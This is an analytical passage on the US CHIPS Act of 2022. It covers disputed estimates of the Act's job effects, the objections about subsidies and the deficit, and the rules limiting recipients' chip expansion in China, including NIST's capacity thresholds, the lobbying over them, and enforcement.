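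- They compared 83 counties that had fabs with counties that had other chip facilities but no fab. The counties with fabs gained about 180 extra jobs each, or 11.8%.

Multiplying the gain by the number of counties gives 15,000–16,000 direct jobs under either comparison. In 2021, the chip industry's main trade association had forecast 42,000. The economists also found more construction work in the affected counties, but no clear effect on total employment.

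Most of the hiring happened before the Act became law. It began around the Senate's vote for USICA in June 2021 and levelled off after Biden signed the final law. Shares in American chip manufacturers had also risen unusually fast on 19 May 2021, the day after Schumer filed USICA. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies expected the subsidies and hired early. SkyWater, a chipmaker in Minnesota, told investors in November 2021 that it was confident the bill would become law, and added 100 jobs at about the same time.

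Chodorow-Reich doubts that the county comparisons prove much. The basic equation is

Y<sub>it</sub> = μ + α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + β(Treated<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here Y is the number of chip jobs in county i in quarter t, μ is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. α captures lasting differences between counties, and γ captures changes common to all counties in a given quarter. β is the number of extra jobs in an affected county after June 2021. γ is estimated from the comparison counties, which together never had more than 3,000 chip jobs. With so few jobs, γ is close to zero, and β is the average increase in the affected counties. The method therefore cannot separate the Act's effect from the effect of anything else that lifted the whole American chip industry at the time.

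The data also lack figures for counties with few employers, which the government withholds to protect companies' confidentiality. These counties held about a quarter of all chip jobs in May 2021.

Chodorow-Reich accepts that national chip employment rose unusually fast between May 2021 and the end of 2022. It grew by about 20,000, or 10.6%, more than the trend in other high-tech industries would predict. The disagreement is over the cause, and the obvious alternative explanation is the chip shortage. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, so it does not explain why hiring did not pick up until the following May or June, and that chip employment did not rise in the same way in Canada.

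However, Canada's chip industry is only about a tenth the size of America's, and a comparison with Germany leads to a different conclusion. German statisticians periodically moved factories from one industry category to another, which caused sudden jumps in the figures. Once Chodorow-Reich removed the jumps, German employment followed nearly the same path as American employment, even though Germany had no CHIPS Act. Neither side could establish for certain whether removing the jumps was correct.

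Chodorow-Reich also suggests that both causes may have been necessary, because the shortage meant that companies had to expand somewhere and the promise of subsidies led them to do it in the United States. This fits SkyWater's statements, in which the company mentioned both. If so, 15,000–16,000 would be too high an estimate of what the Act did alone. Most of the hiring also came years before the new fabs were due to open, so the figure is of little use for judging them.

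### Profitable companies and the deficit

The law's ban on spending incentive money on share buybacks or dividends is a weak answer to Bernie Sanders's objection to subsidising profitable companies, because a company that gets a grant for its fab can give shareholders the cash it would otherwise have spent on building. The ban also doesn't cover the tax credit, which is worth more to many companies. The upside-sharing agreements that Commerce negotiated with some recipients address Sanders's complaint more directly, because they entitle the government to part of the gains if a project does much better than expected.

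A better defence of the subsidies is that a profitable company can still choose to build abroad. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all offer chipmakers tax breaks or grants. In January 2022, local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for Congress to act before submitting construction plans for a second fab in New York. But nobody can observe what the recipients would have built without the money. TSMC later expanded without announcing a larger award, which suggests that the government paid for at least some construction that would have happened anyway.

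The deficit was the other main objection. Congress did not raise taxes or cut other spending to cover the cost, which the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget criticized in *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. The group, which campaigns for lower deficits, pointed out that inflation was at a 40-year high and that more than half of the borrowing would come in the first five years. It also estimated that making the credit permanent would more than double its cost. Congress exempted the bill from the running tally it normally keeps of what new tax and spending laws add to the deficit.

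Erten and colleagues answer this in part by pointing out that new jobs bring in tax and reduce unemployment payments, so the net cost is lower than the headline figure. Chodorow-Reich thinks this effect is too small to matter much, partly because the American labour market in 2021 and 2022 was the tightest in decades, with few idle workers to hire. The case for borrowing the money therefore rests mainly on security. The $240 billion loss that Commerce attributed to the chip shortage in 2021 was three times what the Act was projected to add to the deficit over a decade. But the comparison favours the Act only if the new fabs would prevent a good part of the next such loss, which is doubtful for carmakers because little of the money went to the chips they use.

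## The guardrails on expansion in China

Money is interchangeable, so a ban on spending a grant in China cannot by itself stop the grant from helping to pay for a factory there. Suppose a company has budgeted $10 billion of its own for a fab in Texas, and Commerce gives it $1.28 billion towards the cost. It can spend the whole grant in Texas and put the $1.28 billion it has saved into a fab in China. China hawks in Congress feared this, according to *CHIPS China Guardrails* (Ebrahimi, 2023). The Act forbids spending incentive money on plants outside the United States, and the guardrails also limit what recipients may do with their own money.

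### What a company promises

Section 103 of the U.S. Congress' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), the chip half of the law, requires each recipient to sign an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce by the day of its award. The agreement bars the recipient for ten years from any "significant transaction" that materially expands its capacity to manufacture chips in China or another "foreign country of concern". The other countries are Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary can add more. The agreement also binds the recipient's corporate group, meaning companies linked by at least 80% ownership. The Arnold & Porter law firm's note *CHIPS Act Guardrails* (2022) explained that Congress included foreign parents, so an Asian chipmaker cannot escape the limit by having its American subsidiary take the grant.

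Both exceptions concern legacy chips, which for logic chips means the 28-nanometre generation or older (smaller numbers mean newer processes). A recipient can keep its existing legacy plants and can add legacy capacity that predominantly serves the market of a country of concern. Chips that the Secretary considers critical to national security never count as legacy.

A company must notify Commerce before any significant expansion in these countries, even one it believes is exempt. Commerce then has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If it does, the company has 45 days to prove it has dropped the plan, or Commerce must recover the entire award. The Secretary can waive repayment if the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, which makes them harder to challenge.

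Congress had already limited technology sharing in the January 2021 defence law. During its award, a recipient may not knowingly do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. The term covers, among others, companies based in China and Chinese citizens while they are there. Projects already under way can continue if the agreement lists them. If the recipient itself breaks this restriction, Commerce must take back the full award and cannot negotiate a lesser remedy.

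Companies that claim the manufacturing tax credit face a matching limit on expansion, even if they receive no grant. A company that makes a significant expansion in China within ten years of putting a plant or machine into service must repay the whole credit on that property. After a warning, the company has 45 days to drop the plan. The limits tied to the grant and the credit can end at different times. An award signed in November 2024 binds a company until November 2034, but the credit on a machine that enters service in 2027 binds it until 2037.

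### The thresholds, applied to one plant

Congress did not say how large a "material" expansion was. Commerce did so in September 2023, in NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a rule from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has three main thresholds:

- An expansion is material if new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space add more than 5% to a plant's capacity.
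- An existing legacy plant loses its exemption if such additions raise its capacity by 10% or more.
- A plant "predominately serves" a country's market if at least 85% of its output, by value, goes into final products that people use there.

Increases count cumulatively over the ten years. In December 2023 NIST revised the definition of material expansion to clarify that it includes building any new plant.

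Imagine a recipient with a fab in China whose agreement records a capacity of 600,000 wafers a year.

| Change over ten years | If the fab makes advanced chips | If it makes legacy chips |
|---|---|---|
| New space raises capacity to 630,000 (5%) | Yes | Yes |
| New space raises capacity to 650,000 (8.3%) | No | Yes |
| New space raises capacity to 720,000 (20%) | No | Only if the fab meets the 85% test |
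| The company builds a second fab | No | Only if the new fab meets the 85% test |

Capacity gained from better machines in the existing space does not count towards the 5%, because the definition covers only growth from added space or production lines. However, the impact assessment published with the rule describes upgrades as allowed only if overall capacity does not rise.

If the expanded legacy fab produced $2 billion of chips a year, at least $1.7 billion worth would have to end up in products used in China. A chip that a Chinese factory puts into a phone for export would not count towards that figure. Companies objected that they sell through long chains of distributors and often cannot tell where a chip ends up. NIST replied that the companies could develop ways to track their chips.

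Suppose the same company also owns a $10 billion American fab that received a $1.28 billion grant and a $3.5 billion tax credit. If the company expanded its legacy fab in China by 20% and exported most of the chips, it would have to repay the grant with interest. But it could keep the larger tax credit, because the tax provision exempts expansions that are mainly for legacy chips, wherever the company sells them. If the Chinese fab made advanced chips instead, the company would owe all $4.78 billion.

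### How the guardrails differ from export controls

A company can avoid the guardrails by taking neither a grant nor the credit, but export controls restrict the sale or transfer of certain goods and technology to China whether or not the seller receives a subsidy.

NIST intended the technology limit to be "broader in reach" than the export rules, partly because recipients may have foreign operations that those rules do not cover. NIST warns companies in its guidance on the rule that the guardrails may be stricter than an export licence, so a recipient could hold a valid licence for a project and still break its agreement. A company that upgrades its fab in China within the guardrails may still need an export licence for the machines.

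The United States already restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China when Congress passed the Act, so the expansion limit probably has less effect on the newest fabs than it appears to. Its effect is greater where companies can still get the equipment, including for legacy plants that would export their chips.

### Who wanted what

In late 2021, Intel proposed making silicon wafers at a factory in Chengdu, in south-west China, to ease the shortage, while also seeking money from the chip programme. Taipei Times (2021) reported that the Biden administration opposed the plan on security grounds and Intel shelved it. That December, Raimondo said the law needed rules to keep the money from supporting production in China, but she left Congress to decide whether to write the details itself or let Commerce do so by regulation.

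Some in Congress wanted restrictions that reached well beyond subsidised companies. Cornyn and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed a federal committee to review American investments abroad in chips, medicines, artificial intelligence and other sensitive industries. Ebrahimi attributes the proposal's failure to opposition from business. Chipmakers were more restrained in public than other companies because they were asking the same lawmakers for $39 billion. By July 2022 the investment review had been dropped from the bill, leaving only a condition on companies that took the money. Cornyn said Raimondo might use her own powers to make companies report major investments in China, according to Arnold & Porter.

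The remaining fight was over which chips the condition should cover. Gordon (2022), in *Chipmakers may finally get their $52 billion in CHIPS Act government subsidies*, reported that one draft barred recipients from making chips smaller than 28 nanometres in China. Intel and other chipmakers wanted the Commerce Secretary to set the threshold instead, and one of them argued that a fixed threshold would be meaningless after a few more generations of chips. The Lever's *Intel Begs for a Bailout* cited a report that Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association had lobbied to weaken the guardrails. Intel told Gordon that the industry wanted to avoid harming the competitiveness of companies that took the money.

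In the final text, Congress kept the 28-nanometre line but required Commerce to consider at least every two years whether to add newer technologies to the legacy category. *The CHIPS Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* said that industry would have input into these reviews. The reviews can only widen the category. To narrow it, Commerce would have to declare a type of chip critical to national security.

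American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues that chipmakers persuaded Senate Democrats to change the bill, which angered Republicans. The Republican Study Committee, a large group of House conservatives, attacked the revised bill in a memo titled "Chips for China". The review clause gave the companies part of what they had asked for, but that does not prove that their lobbying produced the clause. Keeping the line up to date was also a reasonable aim in itself.

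The White House said on 18 July that it supported "strong guardrails", but did not endorse a particular threshold. Neither Gordon's report nor Arnold & Porter's note describes a role for Deese or the NEC, or gives the council's position on the guardrails.

### Too weak or too strict

Chuck Grassley of Iowa, like many other Republicans who voted against the bill, thought it would not stop recipients "from turning around and investing in China", TIME reported. He was right that they can still invest there. They can build new legacy fabs for the Chinese market, and a US grant may free up the money to do it. The expansion limit also applies only to companies linked by 80% ownership, so a joint venture can fall outside it. Commerce first proposed 50%, but went back to 80% because Congress had written that figure into the Act. Commerce can still act if the recipient itself takes part in a joint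 venture's expansion.

One argument for the legacy exception is that it keeps Chinese customers dependent on foreign companies' chips. The 85% test is meant to stop those fabs from flooding other countries with cheap chips and undercutting new American fabs. The test addresses the concern about exports but does little about Grassley's objection to investment in China. Raimondo gave House critics a broader assurance in 2023, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *CHIPS Act Guardrails Still Work in Progress, Raimondo Tells House*. She said she did not want "a penny of this money" to help China pull ahead and would not commit funds to any company until the guardrails were in place.

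Chip companies feared that the rules would freeze their Chinese plants for a decade and disrupt ordinary business with customers and suppliers. *"Guardrails" on CHIPS Act Funding to Restrict Investments in China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the restrictions might discourage companies from applying for funding.

Commerce received 27 comments on its March 2023 proposal and gave way on several points. It had proposed treating any investment above $100,000 as significant, as the Los Angeles Times' *Biden to limit growth in China for chipmakers getting U.S. funds* (2023) reported. That is a tiny sum in an industry where a fab costs billions, and Commerce dropped it, leaving each agreement to set its own figure. It also agreed to:

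- measure expansion by added space, so that routine equipment upgrades would not break the rule
- exempt patents, work on technical standards and research within a single corporate group
- let recipients work with Chinese citizens who were lawfully employed in countries such as the United States or South Korea.

Commerce refused to raise the 10% limit to 15% or 25%, or to reduce the 85% test to 50% or 70%. It also rejected a request from TSMC and the Korean chip industry's association, which represents Samsung, to apply the technology limit only to companies already on American export blacklists.

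Ebrahimi thinks many of the concessions removed costs that neither Congress nor the administration had meant to impose. One concession that could matter more lets Commerce record a plant's planned capacity in the agreement, instead of its current output, if the company is still equipping or expanding the plant. A half-equipped fab could then grow for years without breaching the 5% limit, though Commerce can choose to record a lower figure.

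The fear that companies would refuse the money now looks exaggerated, at least for the largest ones. Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung all accepted awards that came with the guardrails. The award list cannot show how many smaller companies did not apply, or whether the guardrails were the reason.

### Enforcement and the Intel deal

NIST estimated in 2023 that the rule would affect fewer than ten companies and bring in at most ten notices a year. It expected few violations, if any, because a company that broke the rules would risk losing its award and damaging its reputation. Monitoring would cost little, since a new fab takes years to build and the trade press would notice it.

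The Congressional Research Service had found no publicly cancelled award by July 2026, so Commerce had probably not reclaimed one for expansion in China. Waivers are harder to trace. NIST's guidance, last updated in October 2025, rules out exemptions and special licences but allows Commerce to negotiate agreements that reduce a security risk. Congress made the companies' records confidential. Commerce must tell congressional committees about a violation within 60 days of finding one, but does not have to tell the public.

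Sargent and colleagues suggested in 2023 that Congress might examine how well the guardrails were working. The Act requires Commerce's inspector general to audit them within four years of the first payment. Because Commerce announced its first final award only in September 2024, that audit may not appear until late 2028.

The December 2023 revision on new plants is the clearest tightening of the rule so far. Commerce could go further without a new law by adding countries of concern or declaring more types of chip critical to national security. A stricter ownership threshold or an end to the legacy exception would need an act of Congress.

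Intel's 2025 equity deal released it from its construction milestones, but that alone would not end its guardrails, because Congress required the limits on China for every award, while Commerce negotiates milestones with each company. Two months after the deal, NIST's guidance still applied both limits to every company with a CHIPS agreement and made no exception for Intel. Intel's guardrails therefore probably remain in force, unless the new contract changed the legal status of the money. Intel would also remain bound by the separate tax rule for any credit it has claimed, because that rule does not depend on its contract with Commerce.
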